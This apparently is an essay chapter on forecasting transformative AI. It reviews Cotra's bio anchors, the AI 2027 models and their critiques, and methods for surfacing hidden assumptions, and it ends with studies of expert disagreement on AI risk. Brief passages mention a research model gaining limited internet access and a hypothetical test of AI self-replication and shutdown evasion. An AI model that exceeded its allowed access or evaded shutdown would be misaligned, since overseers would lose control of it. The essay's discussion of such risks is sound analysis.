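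A simplified version of the forecast, with only the medium-horizon anchor, steady growth and no limit on spending, shows which numbers matter. The gap between 10²³ and 3 × 10³⁴ operations is about 11.5 tenfold steps. For this anchor, Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two years, up to a thousandfold in total, or three steps. Cheaper computing and higher spending have to supply the other 8.5 steps. Together they provide about 0.27 steps a year, which takes 31 years and leads to 2051, close to her own median.

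| Change to the simplified model | Year |
|---|---|
| None | 2051 |
| Requirement of the short-horizon anchor | 2042 |
| Requirement of the long-horizon anchor | 2061 |
| Computing prices halve every 1.5 years | 2044 |
| Computing prices halve every 3.5 years | 2056 |
| Algorithms improve threefold a year, with the thousandfold limit | 2051 |
| No limit on algorithms, with the original rate | 2047 |
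| Algorithms improve threefold a year, with no limit | 2035 |

The last three rows show the weakness of changing one number at a time. Much faster algorithmic progress alone doesn't change the date, because progress only reaches its limit sooner. Removing the limit alone brings the date forward by four years, and making both changes brings it forward by sixteen. A reader therefore also has to vary numbers in pairs, especially where one caps another.

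### Analogies inside the numbers

The biological comparisons are easy to see because Cotra named the anchors after them, but other comparisons are less visible. She based her rate of algorithmic progress mainly on Hernandez and Brown's *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), which found that the computation needed to match AlexNet's image recognition fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019, halving every 16 months.

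Cotra then slowed this down to two to three years, because researchers could work directly on a clear, narrow test such as image recognition, and she doubted that they would improve as fast at something nobody had yet built. Both the original figure and the adjustment depend on how much training an advanced AI resembles training a program to label photographs. She acknowledged that this number had little support, writing "I have done very little research into algorithmic progress trends". Of the model's four main components, she had spent the least time on this one.

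Cotra also had to estimate how much less efficient the AI of 2020 was than a brain, and chose a factor of about 300, give or take a factor of ten. Years later, in a comment reported in *Open Thread 422*, David Schneider-Joseph pointed out that she had based this partly on how dialysis machines compare with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Such comparisons would have given nearly the same answer twenty years earlier or later, so they contain almost no information about AI in 2020. In the simplified model, a factor of 300 in the requirement shifts the forecast date by about nine years.

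A reader can look for such analogies by asking where each number came from and whether different facts about AI would have changed it.

### Yudkowsky's objection and the reply

Yudkowsky thought better numbers would not have fixed the forecast. In his dialogue *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), he argues that brains and computers use computation so differently that we can infer almost nothing about how much one needs from how much the other needs. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody expects AGI to arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. We reject that comparison at once because we know how differently brains and chips use energy. Yudkowsky thought we would reject the comparison of computation just as quickly if we understood how each uses it.

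In his view, the date depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building AI, and how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge. Of these, only the available computing power can be read off a graph. He cited the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1988 estimated the brain's computing power and predicted fairly accurately when supercomputers would match it. They matched it in 2008, but human-level AI did not follow.

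Yudkowsky also tested Cotra's rate of algorithmic progress by applying it to the past. If the computation required halves every two to three years, researchers using the methods of 2006 should have been able to match any AI result of 2021 with about fifty times the computing power. He found this absurd because deep learning, the approach behind all the later results, was only beginning in 2006. The same check can be applied to any growth rate in a few minutes. He suspected that such loosely supported numbers explained how the report arrived at thirty years, a forecast people have long joked is always given for AI.

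Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that the report sets a bound on the date rather than an exact date. If one expensive route to transformative AI becomes affordable by some year, somebody will probably have taken it or found a cheaper one by then. New methods would therefore make the date earlier, and the report allows for this. He added that if AI arrives when he or Yudkowsky expects, forecasts of "a few decades" made over the last few decades will have been fairly good, and that colleagues had drawn medians of 15 years or less from the same report.

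This defence only works if the expensive route would succeed at all, which Yudkowsky doubted. It also doesn't quite match how Cotra presented her result. She saw reasons to think her dates were too late, but she moved them later because a claim this large carries a burden of proof, and she ended up treating 2050 as a rough central estimate. Someone who read 2050 as a soft upper limit would have been less surprised by the next six years.

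Other forecasters accepted the inputs they were asked about but rejected the model's answer. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* describes a tournament in which superforecasters, people selected for their accuracy on short-range questions, predicted some of the quantities in Cotra's model. With their numbers, the model gave about a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070, but their own median answer was 3.75%. The nearly tenfold gap must come from something they were not asked to estimate, such as the number of operations required or whether computation is enough, so that is where to look for the hidden assumption.

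### What happened to the forecast

The blogger Scott Alexander's retrospective *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) compares Cotra's trends with what followed. She was close on spending and on the price of computing, but she expected algorithms to improve by about 30% a year, and Epoch AI estimates that they improved by 200%, or threefold. The effective amount of computation therefore grew by a factor of 10.7 a year, not the 3.6 that Alexander attributes to her model. The post-2025 rates in the simplified version multiply to only about 2.6, probably because Cotra expected faster growth in the first few years.

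Alexander blames the choice of test. Estimates of algorithmic progress differ about tenfold depending on whether researchers measure it on an easy task or a hard one, and matching AlexNet was an easy task by 2019. Cotra had expected progress to be slower on the hard task, but it was faster. Her model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those many forecasters now consider most likely. Marius Hobbhahn, who leads the AI safety group Apollo Research, had noted that the model used single values rather than ranges for the growth rates, which made the result look more certain than it was.

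Later estimates are higher still. Ho and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves roughly sixfold a year. To see how much the rate matters, suppose a developer trains a model with 10²⁶ operations in 2026.

That figure is lower than all of Cotra's anchors, but the anchors are measured in operations at 2020 efficiency, so the figure must be converted to the same unit. If the operations needed for a given result halve every two years, then after six years 10²⁶ operations are equivalent to about 8 × 10²⁶. If efficiency triples each year, they are equivalent to about 7 × 10²⁸, which is past the lifetime anchor. If it grows sixfold each year, they are equivalent to about 5 × 10³⁰, most of the way to the short-horizon anchor. The same training run can fall in very different places on Cotra's scale depending on the assumed rate of efficiency gain, and counting the operations more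 carefully would not resolve the difference.

These facts support Yudkowsky on an important point, since Cotra's forecast went most wrong on the growth of knowledge, which she could not read off a graph. But he also suspected that a scaled-up version of GPT-3's design would stop improving at about the level he imagined for GPT-4, and models descended from that design have gone far beyond that level. Alexander argues that progress stayed smooth and measurable, as Cotra had assumed. His critics reply that reasoning models compute for longer before they answer, which changed what a given amount of training could achieve, and that a forecasting model based on training alone could not account for this.

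Alexander concludes that correcting the rate of algorithmic progress would have brought the forecast very close. Judging by the simplified model, Cotra's limit on total progress would also have had to be removed. An update of a related model shows how much the date depends on other inputs. In 2023 Davidson extended Cotra's approach to include recursive self-improvement, and his model put full automation of the economy around 2040. John Crox revised the model in 2025. Using Epoch AI's growth rates alone moved the date to late 2034, and using a new estimate of how much research AI could already automate, alone, moved it to 2032. Both changes together moved it to late 2028. Crox's central scenario, which also allows for slower growth in spending, gave 2027 or 2028. His aggressive scenario gave 2026, his conservative one gave 2035, and the mean was about 2030.

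### A curve that reaches infinity

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes AI becoming superintelligent in 2027. One of the models behind it forecast when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, which could do an AI researcher's job about 30 times as fast and as cheaply as a person. The model used the *time horizon*, a measure from METR, a research group that tests AI systems. An AI system's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete with a given success rate, measured by how long they take people. The model started from a horizon of 15 minutes at 80% success, which doubled in 4.5 months.

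The forecasters gave about 40% probability to ordinary exponential growth in the horizon and about 40% to a faster curve, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The blogger titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, worked out what this second curve implies. If the first doubling takes T₀ and each later one is shorter by a fraction α, then n doublings take

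T₀ × (1 − (1 − α)ⁿ) / α

As n grows, (1 − α)ⁿ shrinks towards zero, so even infinitely many doublings take only T₀/α, which is 45 months with these numbers. After that the equation has no meaningful answer. For 2030, for example, it gives a time horizon that is a complex number.

The limit of 45 months doesn't depend on where AI starts or how good it needs to become. The table shows the wait until AI can do tasks that take a person ten years, the threshold that one of the forecasters, Eli Lifland, used. It assumes 2,000 working hours a year and leaves out the model's other steps. The last column starts from a horizon of 15 nanoseconds, an absurdly low value that a Reddit user tried in the project's simulation.

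| Reduction in each doubling time | Wait from 15 minutes | Wait from 15 nanoseconds |
|---|---|---|
| None (exponential) | 73 months | 234 months |
| 5% | 51 months | 84 months |
| 10% | 37 months | 45 months |
| 15% | 28 months | 30 months |

With the 10% reduction, assuming that the AI of 2025 was sixty billion times worse delays the forecast date by only eight months. The date therefore hardly depends on what AI could already do, which was the only part of the forecast that researchers had measured. It depends much more on the 10%, which the forecasters at first used as a single value with little explanation.

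They did give three reasons to expect growth to speed up. METR's data showed a doubling time of 3.5 months in 2024 and 2025, compared with 7 months since 2019. They also thought that a person who can do a one-month project needs few new skills for a two-month one, and that an AI better than people at everything would have no limit on the length of its tasks. titotal answered that a recent speedup could be a one-time change of pace, and that AI might find long tasks especially hard because there are fewer examples of them to learn from. Even if all three reasons are good, they support only faster-than-exponential growth in general, and don't determine which of the infinitely many such curves to use.

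Lifland read the critique before titotal published it, agreed to drop one of the arguments, and added a range for the 10% in an updated model. He and his colleagues defended the general approach, noting that forecasts that include intuitive estimates are common and often useful. They also argued, fairly and with titotal's acknowledgement, that a curve can be a good approximation for a few years even if it fails later, and that the model switched to another method once AI reached the threshold.

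In December 2025 the team replaced the model with AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which moved the forecast for automated coding later by years. Like Cotra's model, it assumes that AI reaches an ability once it has enough effective computation. Lifland has since written that the median of his overall forecast in 2025 was 2030, later than the old model's December 2028, because he distrusted that model, and that 2030 now looks more accurate to him. The acceleration measured since 2024 shows that he and his colleagues were right to consider more than a simple exponential, but it doesn't favour the curve they chose over others.

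### A forecast with three numbers

By August 2026 the team had concluded that the time horizon was a poor basis for a date. Nobody knew what horizon would correspond to automated coding, or whether any finite one would, and people who disagreed about the shape of the curve got very different answers. The team now prefers to measure how many times faster AI makes software engineers at AI companies work, and offers a simple version of this method with three parameters. This version forecasts the arrival of an "automated coder", an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding.

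A speedup of 1 means that AI gives no help, so the model assumes that the speedup minus one grows exponentially:

T = D × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

Here u is today's speedup, U is the speedup at which coding counts as automated, and D is the time it takes for the speedup minus one to double. Kokotajlo, who leads the project, chose medians of 2 for u, 20 for U and 5 months for D. The speedup minus one must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19), or about 4.2, doublings. That is about 21 months, so counting from August 2026, coding would be automated in the spring of 2028.

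| Speedup today | Doubling time | Speedup needed | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | 21 months |
| 1.2 | 5 months | 20 | 33 months |
| 4 | 5 months | 20 | 13 months |
| 2 | 3.5 months | 20 | 15 months |
| 2 | 7 months | 20 | 30 months |
| 2 | 5 months | 10 | 16 months |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 | 25 months |

All three numbers affect the date, but none moves it by decades. The range for today's speedup reflects conflicting evidence. METR found a speedup of between 1.04 and 1.2, but thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. In an April 2026 survey, Anthropic's employees gave answers averaging 4. Some estimates differ only because they define the speedup differently. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates a speedup of 1.6 for engineering but only 1.15 to 1.2 for AI progress as a whole, because engineering is one part of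 the work.

The doubling time comes largely from the same surveys, in which the reported speedup rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Taken literally, that is a doubling about every two months. The team lengthened the doubling time to about 3.5 months because one unusually strong model had raised the last figure, and Kokotajlo lengthened it further because colleagues he trusts thought growth was slower. If employees exaggerate by a constant proportion, the estimate of today's speedup is too high but the doubling time is still right. If they exaggerate more as enthusiasm for AI grows, the doubling time is also too short, and both errors make the forecast too early.

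The table also leaves out the choice of curve. If the speedup follows an S-curve and levels off at 15, it never reaches 20, and a few years of data can't show that ceiling, just as data from the mid-1990s couldn't show where internet use would level off. In the team's full model, the share of coding tasks that AI can do follows an S-curve, but the team set the ceiling above 100% because it expects AI to do all of them eventually. With a ceiling of 95%, the automated coder would never arrive. For a reader who doubts the forecast, this assumption is worth examining before debating whether the doubling time is four months or six.

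### When several methods agree

The team also kept its method based on time horizons and added one based on the revenue of the leading AI company. Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him nearly the same date, which made him somewhat more confident. He got a similar date from a fourth method, based on how closely events had followed *AI 2027*. He had chosen the parameters before calculating the results.

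Agreement between methods is good evidence to the extent that they could have disagreed. Suppose three estimates each have a typical error of σ, and the correlation between any two of the errors is ρ. The typical error of their average is then

σ × √((1 + 2ρ) / 3)

Averaging cuts the error by 42% if the errors are uncorrelated (ρ = 0), but by only 7% if ρ is 0.8.

There are several reasons to expect a high correlation here. In the full model, all three methods use the same assumptions about how fast computing power and algorithms will improve. They also extend trends from the same few years, when AI progress sped up. If that speedup was temporary, all three dates are too early. The same people also chose the parameters for all three methods. Someone who already expects automated coding in 2028 may, without noticing, find a revenue threshold plausible because it leads to that date. The team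 acknowledges this possible bias and adds that Lifland had seen the results of the simple speedup model before he chose his numbers for it.

Cotra's model had raised the same suspicion. Kokotajlo recalls replacing the numbers in her spreadsheet with ones he thought more accurate and getting a median of around 2030. Yudkowsky asked why people didn't admit that their intuition came first, if the same model could give 2030 or 2050. Kokotajlo answered that working with the model had changed his intuitions, although he accepted that people generally fit models to what they already believe. One reader of Alexander's retrospective wondered whether Cotra would have adjusted some other number if a correct rate of algorithmic progress had produced a date that sounded unreasonable in 2020.

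No one can test that about a forecast from 2020, but forecasters can make new ones easier to trust. Different people, including someone who expects a much later date, could choose the parameters for each method without seeing the others' results. The team could also apply each method to data ending in 2023 and check what it would have predicted for 2026. If the methods still agree, their agreement is better evidence about AI and depends less on who made the forecast.

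## Bringing unstated assumptions to the surface

Varying the numbers in a forecast can't reveal an assumption that isn't one of those numbers. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project acknowledged that it had not been clear about what its dates meant. They could be when the team actually expected AI to reach each milestone, or when AI would reach it if nobody deliberately slowed it down, for example through government intervention. The team's supplementary documents implied that the forecasters had allowed for such slowdowns, but they had not thought much about the question, and some had explicitly assumed there would be no deliberate slowdown.

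A forecast that assumes no slowdown in AI development can differ a lot from one that allows for a slowdown. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance of automated coding by spring 2028 if nobody slows AI down, and a 30% chance of a slowdown long enough to rule that date out. The overall chance of automated coding by then is 0.7 × 0.5, or 35%. Averaging one member's 50% with another's 35% would produce an estimate of neither probability. The team has since agreed to forecast what will happen if AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, and has edited its documents to match. Publishing a model's equations and parameters, as these forecasters do, doesn't guarantee that its makers have noticed everything it assumes.

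### Listing what has to be true

Intelligence analysts use a procedure called the *key assumptions check*. Artner, Girven and Bruce, in *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, define it as a systematic effort to state and question the assumptions that guide how an analyst reads the evidence. The CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer* (2009) includes it among 12 techniques for challenging one's own judgement. The check works backwards from the conclusion:

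1. Write the forecast in one sentence, with its date.
2. List everything, stated or unstated, that must be true for the forecast to come true.
3. For each item, ask why it must be true and what could make it false.
4. Keep the items the forecast cannot do without, and write down what event would make you give each one up.

A well-known example is the search for a sniper who killed people around Washington in October 2002. The police were looking for a white man acting alone and driving a white van, but the killers were two black men in a dark blue car. If the police had written down their assumptions, they might have noticed how much of the search depended on a few witnesses being right about the van, though they still would not have known who the killers were.

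The check works well at the start of a project, before anyone has committed to an answer. Readers can also use it on someone else's finished forecast, because it requires only the conclusion and the reasoning. Its weakness is that the list of assumptions has no natural end, because every forecast also depends on assumptions too obvious to be worth listing.

In *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993) at the research organisation RAND offered a way to sort a plan's assumptions. They were working for the US Army, which was planning up to 30 years ahead by extending trends. This produced a plausible picture of the future, but in uncertain times no single picture is very likely to be right. The RAND team instead started from the plan and asked, for each assumption, whether the plan would have to change substantially if it were false, and whether a plausible event could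 make it false within the planning period. Assumptions that meet both conditions are load-bearing and vulnerable, and they deserve most of the attention.

For each of these assumptions, planners then look for three things. A *signpost* is an event or threshold that shows the assumption is failing. A *shaping action* makes the assumption more likely to hold, and a *hedging action* prepares for its failure. Dewar's later book, also called *Assumption-Based Planning*, explains the difference between the two kinds of action with the example of someone who needs an unreliable car to get to a dinner date. Repairing the car is a shaping action, and joining a breakdown service is a hedging action. A forecaster mostly needs the signposts, but governments and companies that rely on the forecast need all three.

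Dewar recommends the method for uncertain times and for plans that are fairly complete, because people with only a vague plan have not yet made the choices that expose its assumptions. He also advises giving the list to an outsider and saying that it contains every load-bearing assumption the planners could think of. Outsiders often add an assumption that seems obvious to them. In late 2000, his team told the head of planning at a manufacturing company that its plans seemed to be based on the economic boom continuing. The planner was surprised but agreed to consider a downturn, and the market turned down before the company had finished considering it.

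Dewar reports that a typical application of assumption-based planning turns up at least one or two hidden assumptions of this kind. That is encouraging, but he is describing his own method, and he admits that it is difficult to count the surprises it has prevented. In 1993, Dewar and colleagues conceded that nothing done in the short term could prove that a planning method works, and instead considered whether planners found it useful. There seems to be no controlled test of assumption-based planning or of the key assumptions check.

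### Bringing in people who disagree

In about 1980, the business scholars Richard Mason and Ian Mitroff built a procedure around the outsider's advantage. In *assumption surfacing*, an organisation divides people into groups that agree internally and differ as much as possible from one another. Each group defends a different strategy. It lists everyone whose behaviour affects whether the strategy will work, writes down what it must assume about each of them, and rates every assumption for importance and certainty. The groups then present their lists, argue about the assumptions that matter most, and look for evidence on those still in dispute. In one case, managers at a drug company could not agree on whether to raise or lower a price, and much of the disagreement was about whether doctors cared what a drug cost.

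This takes days of many people's time, so it suits a large decision on which an organisation is already divided. For a forecast about AI, one group might be people who compare AI to electricity and another people who compare it to remote workers. Each group would have to say what it assumes about customers, regulators and chip makers.

David Schweiger and his colleagues tested a similar debate in a 1986 laboratory study of groups making business decisions. Groups that debated opposed plans made better recommendations and identified better assumptions than groups that sought consensus, although the consensus groups were happier with the result. Having half of each group criticise the other half's plan also worked better than seeking consensus, but exposed assumptions less well than the debate did. Artner and colleagues report less favourable results for appointing a devil's advocate, who argues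 against the group's view whether or not they believe the argument. Studies found that this doesn't necessarily make people re-examine their assumptions and sometimes makes them more confident in the view they already preferred. It is probably better to find someone who really expects a different future.

### Imagining that the forecast has failed

The psychologist Gary Klein popularised the *premortem* in 2007. In *Performing a Project Premortem*, he contrasts it with ordinary criticism, in which people ask what might go wrong. In a premortem, the leader announces that the project has already failed and asks what did go wrong. Everyone writes down reasons alone, including ones they would normally be too polite to mention. They then read them out one at a time, starting with the project manager, who afterwards revises the plan. A forecasting team could begin with "It is January 2029, and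 we were badly wrong". MITRE's *Premortem Tool* (2018), a guide from an American research organisation, recommends the exercise at the start of an activity and lists uncovering hidden assumptions among its aims.

In *The premortem*, Collins retells one of Klein's examples, about a team writing algorithms for military planners. During the premortem, a member who had said nothing until then pointed out that the algorithms would not run efficiently on the laptops used in the field. Nobody had stated the assumption that they would. The exercise suits teams like this one, where someone already has a doubt but no good moment to raise it.

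Klein supported the method by citing a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington, which he said showed that imagining an event has already occurred makes people 30% better at correctly identifying reasons for it. Collins points out that people in the study who treated the event as certain gave about 30% *more* reasons than people who treated it as possible, but nobody assessed whether the reasons were any good.

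Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins tested the full premortem in 2010. They asked 178 students to assess a lockdown plan for an H1N1 flu outbreak, each using one of five methods. The premortem lowered confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing pros and cons or listing cons alone. In *Premortem* (2020), Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott found a similar fall among 53 students who assessed a university's response to a security breach. Their second experiment, with 43 students, found no clear difference between groups and individuals, so a forecaster working alone can reasonably try the method.

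But lower confidence is an improvement only for people who were overconfident. In *Social Prediction and the "Allegiance Bias"*, Markman and Hirt asked people to explain an imaginary victory by one of two college football teams. People who supported neither team then thought the victory they had explained was more likely. So imagining that a forecast failed may make failure seem more likely even if the reasons are poor. Forecasters can guard against this by also imagining that the event happened much earlier than forecast. Fans kept favouring their own team whichever victory they had explained, which suggests that the exercise may do little for someone strongly attached to a forecast.

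In the most relevant experiment on what people find in a premortem, as Collins describes it, Gallop and Bischoff (2016) gave 101 experienced programme managers and engineers, in teams of four to six, a plan for fitting a torpedo with a fuse that would set it off near its target as well as on contact. The teams had 45 minutes to find risks, and an expert panel scored their lists without knowing which method each team had used. Premortem teams found more risks that were both creative and plausible than brainstorming teams did. They were also better at finding the unexpected problems that had been missed in the real project behind the exercise. *Improving Planning*, a thesis, found that teams drawn from 52 army cadets made fewer fouls in field exercises after a premortem than after a standard military review.

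The largest set of studies is less favourable. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021) reports work by Gandhi, Annie Duke and Maurice Schweitzer in which 2,345 people predicted sports results, set health goals or solved anagrams. Premortems reduced confidence, especially compared with imagining success. But they led people to blame the imagined failure on luck, the weather and other things outside their control, and made them no more likely to act, for example by researching the question or updating a prediction. A forecaster should therefore ask which step in the reasoning was wrong, because an answer such as "a war broke out" may be true without revealing anything about the forecast.

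### Considering the opposite and replacing words

*Considering the opposite* takes a minute or two and is well suited to moments when new evidence arrives. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, tested it in two experiments. In one, people with firm views on the death penalty read studies of whether it deters murder. Some were told to be as fair and unbiased as possible. Others were told to ask themselves whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had reached the opposite result. Considering the opposite reduced bias more than the appeal to fairness, both here and in the other experiment, which was about first impressions of people's personalities. The two experiments had only 150 participants in total, but the comparison is useful because most forecasters already believe they are trying to be fair.

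Considering the opposite also weakens *anchoring*, the tendency to stay close to the first number one hears. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer showed in 2000 that experts in a real setting were less influenced by a suggested value after listing arguments against it. Someone who has just read a well-known date for AGI could list arguments against that date before choosing their own. But this method won't reveal an assumption that the forecast and its opposite share. For example, someone who argues first for 2028 and then for 2045 may assume both times that nobody will slow AI down.

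When two people use the same word and reach different conclusions, it often helps to replace the word with what each of them means by it, as Kokotajlo proposed for "outside view". For example, a company could have an "automated coder", as the AI Futures Project defines it, and still want to keep its human programmers, even though the term suggests an AI that leaves them with nothing to do. The team's own misunderstanding came from the ambiguous word "forecast", and replacing it with "what we expect to happen" or "what could happen at full speed" would have exposed the problem at once. Nobody seems to have tested this method in an experiment. The case for it is that it takes little effort, and that if a disagreement disappears once the word is replaced, the disagreement was about the word.

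### A popular technique under test

The *analysis of competing hypotheses*, which Heuer designed for CIA analysts, shows why the lack of tests matters. An analyst draws a table with possible explanations across the top and pieces of evidence down the side, marks whether each piece is consistent with each explanation, and prefers the explanation with the fewest inconsistencies. The method is meant to stop analysts from collecting support for their first idea. *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, Heuer's own account, calls it a "surprisingly effective, proven process".

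*The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) describes a randomised trial that trained half of 50 working analysts in the method. All of them then worked on the same problem, with four hypotheses and 12 pieces of evidence. The trained analysts were no more accurate, and their reasoning was less consistent. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) examines the probabilities the analysts gave, which also suggested that the method might have done some harm.

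Dhami, Belton and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation*, review details that suggest why the training made so little difference. Of the untrained analysts, 80% drew up a similar table without being told to, and most of the trained ones ignored the advice to count only the evidence against each hypothesis. They also review a trial with 191 law students, in which the method again had no effect and only about a third of those trained in it said they had used the table. In their own experiment with 161 students and staff, people showed less bias when the hypotheses ran down the side of the table, but not when they ran across the top, as Heuer recommended.

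With 25 analysts in each group, the trial could have missed a modest benefit. Some older evidence also favours the method. Artner and colleagues cite a 2004 experiment in which it reduced bias, but only among people without a professional background in intelligence. They also reviewed a small sample of intelligence reports and found that those using structured techniques covered a wider range of outcomes. However, the people who wrote those reports had chosen to use the techniques, so they may have been more thorough anyway. *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* uses the term "goodness heuristic" for the habit of adopting a technique because it seems good when one thinks about it.

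The key assumptions check could be another example of this habit, though its aim is more modest than that of Heuer's table, which is supposed to produce a more accurate judgement. The check is only supposed to produce a list of assumptions, and a reader can see whether any of them are new. Nobody has shown that people who make such lists go on to forecast better.

### A check on a two-year forecast

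Suppose someone predicts in December 2026 that within two years AI will do all of a software engineer's work. At least three words in this prediction are ambiguous. "All" might mean writing code or the whole job. "Do" might mean that AI could do the work or that companies will hand it over. "Work" might mean what engineers did in 2026 or what they will do in 2028, which could include new tasks such as supervising AI. One precise version is that by the end of 2028, at least one large software company will have AI doing everything its engineers did in 2026, with nobody checking the results.

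Suppose also that the forecaster relies on the simple speedup model with Kokotajlo's medians, which predicts that coding will be automated in about May 2028. The table lists the main assumptions this forecast depends on. The ratings are rough judgements, and disagreements about them are worth discussing.

| Assumption | Likely to fail by the end of 2028? | What changes if it fails | Signpost |
|---|---|---|---|
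| The speedup (minus one) keeps doubling about every five months | Possibly | With a seven-month doubling, coding is automated only in early 2029 | Repeated surveys and timed tests of programmers |
| AI that can write the code can also do the rest of the job | Quite likely | The forecast is false even if coding is automated | Companies let AI agree requirements with customers |
| AI becomes reliable enough to work unchecked | Quite likely | Engineers stay on as checkers | Companies release important software that no person has reviewed |
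| Developers find enough training data for long projects | Possibly | A delay of unknown length | AI improves much more slowly on work whose results are hard to check |
| Nobody slows AI development down for long | Possibly | A delay about as long as the slowdown | Leading companies stop training for months, or governments agree limits |
| AI costs less to run than an engineer's salary | Unlikely | Companies hand over only part of the work | The price of a finished task |
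| Supplies of chips and electricity keep growing | Unlikely | A delay of months | Companies cancel data centres already under construction |

The forecast depends on the assumptions about the rest of the job and about working unchecked, and either could be false. The forecaster's model measures only how fast AI is improving at code. If Narayanan is right that writing and debugging code was only about a third of software engineering, it doesn't directly measure progress on the other two thirds. Some evidence supports the forecaster. The AI Futures Project mentions preliminary results in which Anthropic's model Opus 5 matched human experts at "research taste", the judgement of which research ideas are worth pursuing, although only on tasks with checkable answers. But one member of the team thinks the bottleneck for automated coding may be whether people can trust the AI's reasoning and aims,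 and Lifland expects that a proper treatment of training data would make the forecast somewhat later.

It is tempting to turn such a list into a probability by multiplication. If a forecast needs five things to go right and each has an independent 80% chance, the chance of all five is

0.8⁵ ≈ 33%

A forecast can be doubtful even when every step seems likely, but the steps are seldom independent. An AI reliable enough to work unchecked would probably also be good at much of the rest of the job. If the first of five assumptions has an 80% chance of being true, and each of the others has a 95% chance once the earlier ones hold, the chance that all five hold is about 65%. A sceptic can also make almost any forecast look unlikely by dividing it into enough steps, especially if they leave out other routes to the same outcome. Listing the assumptions is therefore more useful for deciding what to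 investigate than for calculating a probability.

The assumption about a slowdown has already been tested in a small way. On August 18, 2026, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a further pause, from September 20 to October 1, in training and evaluating the company's most capable models, after a research model gained limited internet access. A forecaster who had written down only "no government intervention" would have missed both pauses, because the company chose to make them itself.

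If the assumption was that nobody would pause at all, it has failed, but the forecast has hardly changed. The two pauses lasted about 25 days in total. Even if they had stopped all progress at every company, which they did not, they would have moved the forecast date only from May to June 2028. The forecast has about seven months to spare before the end of 2028, so it depends on the assumption that no slowdown will delay the leading developers by more than about seven months. A signpost needs such a threshold, or every short pause will seem to refute the forecast.

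Some people are working to make that version fail. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July on a plan for the United States and China to agree on a "verified slowdown". Thomas Larsen, a co-author of *AI 2027*, told Axios that under the plan development would take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year". A slowdown on that scale would almost certainly make the two-year forecast wrong, even if its estimates of what AI could do at full speed were correct.

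## What studies of AI experts show about why they disagree

Even when a forecast's assumptions are listed, one expert may accept them and another reject them. The two may compare AI to different things, define AGI differently, know different things, trust different people, or differ in what they stand to gain and how easily they worry. Researchers have studied why experts disagree by having them argue with one another, surveying them, and analysing their public statements. Most of this work concerns how dangerous AI is, but it also covers disagreements about timelines.

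### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran an *adversarial collaboration*, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse that would keep the population below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the results in full, and a journal version appeared as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025).

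The researchers recruited 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about the risk. The sceptics, nine superforecasters and two experts, had all put the chance of extinction below 1% in an earlier tournament. The concerned participants were experts, many of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study. Participants debated on an online forum, and every two weeks each had a video call with someone from the other group. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

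| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

The debate caused little of even this small convergence. Six members of the concerned group lowered their forecasts and none raised them, but three of the six said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take the risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. Participants in adversarial collaborations in other fields don't often switch sides either. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scientists who had taken part in such collaborations, about 34% reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and 41% gave more complicated answers.

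Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the gap. One was that the groups had misunderstood each other. Critics of the earlier tournament had suspected this, so the researchers asked participants to summarise the other side's views during their calls. Both groups did this well, then and in later surveys, which the researchers count as moderate evidence against this explanation.

Another explanation was that the groups expected different things to happen in the next few years. Participants and researchers proposed about 250 possible *cruxes*, questions whose answers would change a person's mind about a larger question. Most of these would have an answer by 2030. If the groups disagreed mainly about the near future, some of the answers should bring them much closer together.

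The best candidate for a crux was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown without human help. The researchers calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. Most of that narrowing would come from the concerned group worrying slightly less if nobody had found such a system by the end of 2030. If somebody did find one, the median sceptic's estimate of the risk would rise from 0.1% to 1%, but the median sceptic thought such a finding only 1% likely. AI's effect on the economy over the next few years, though much debated, was a weak crux for both groups.

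### Agreement about the distant future

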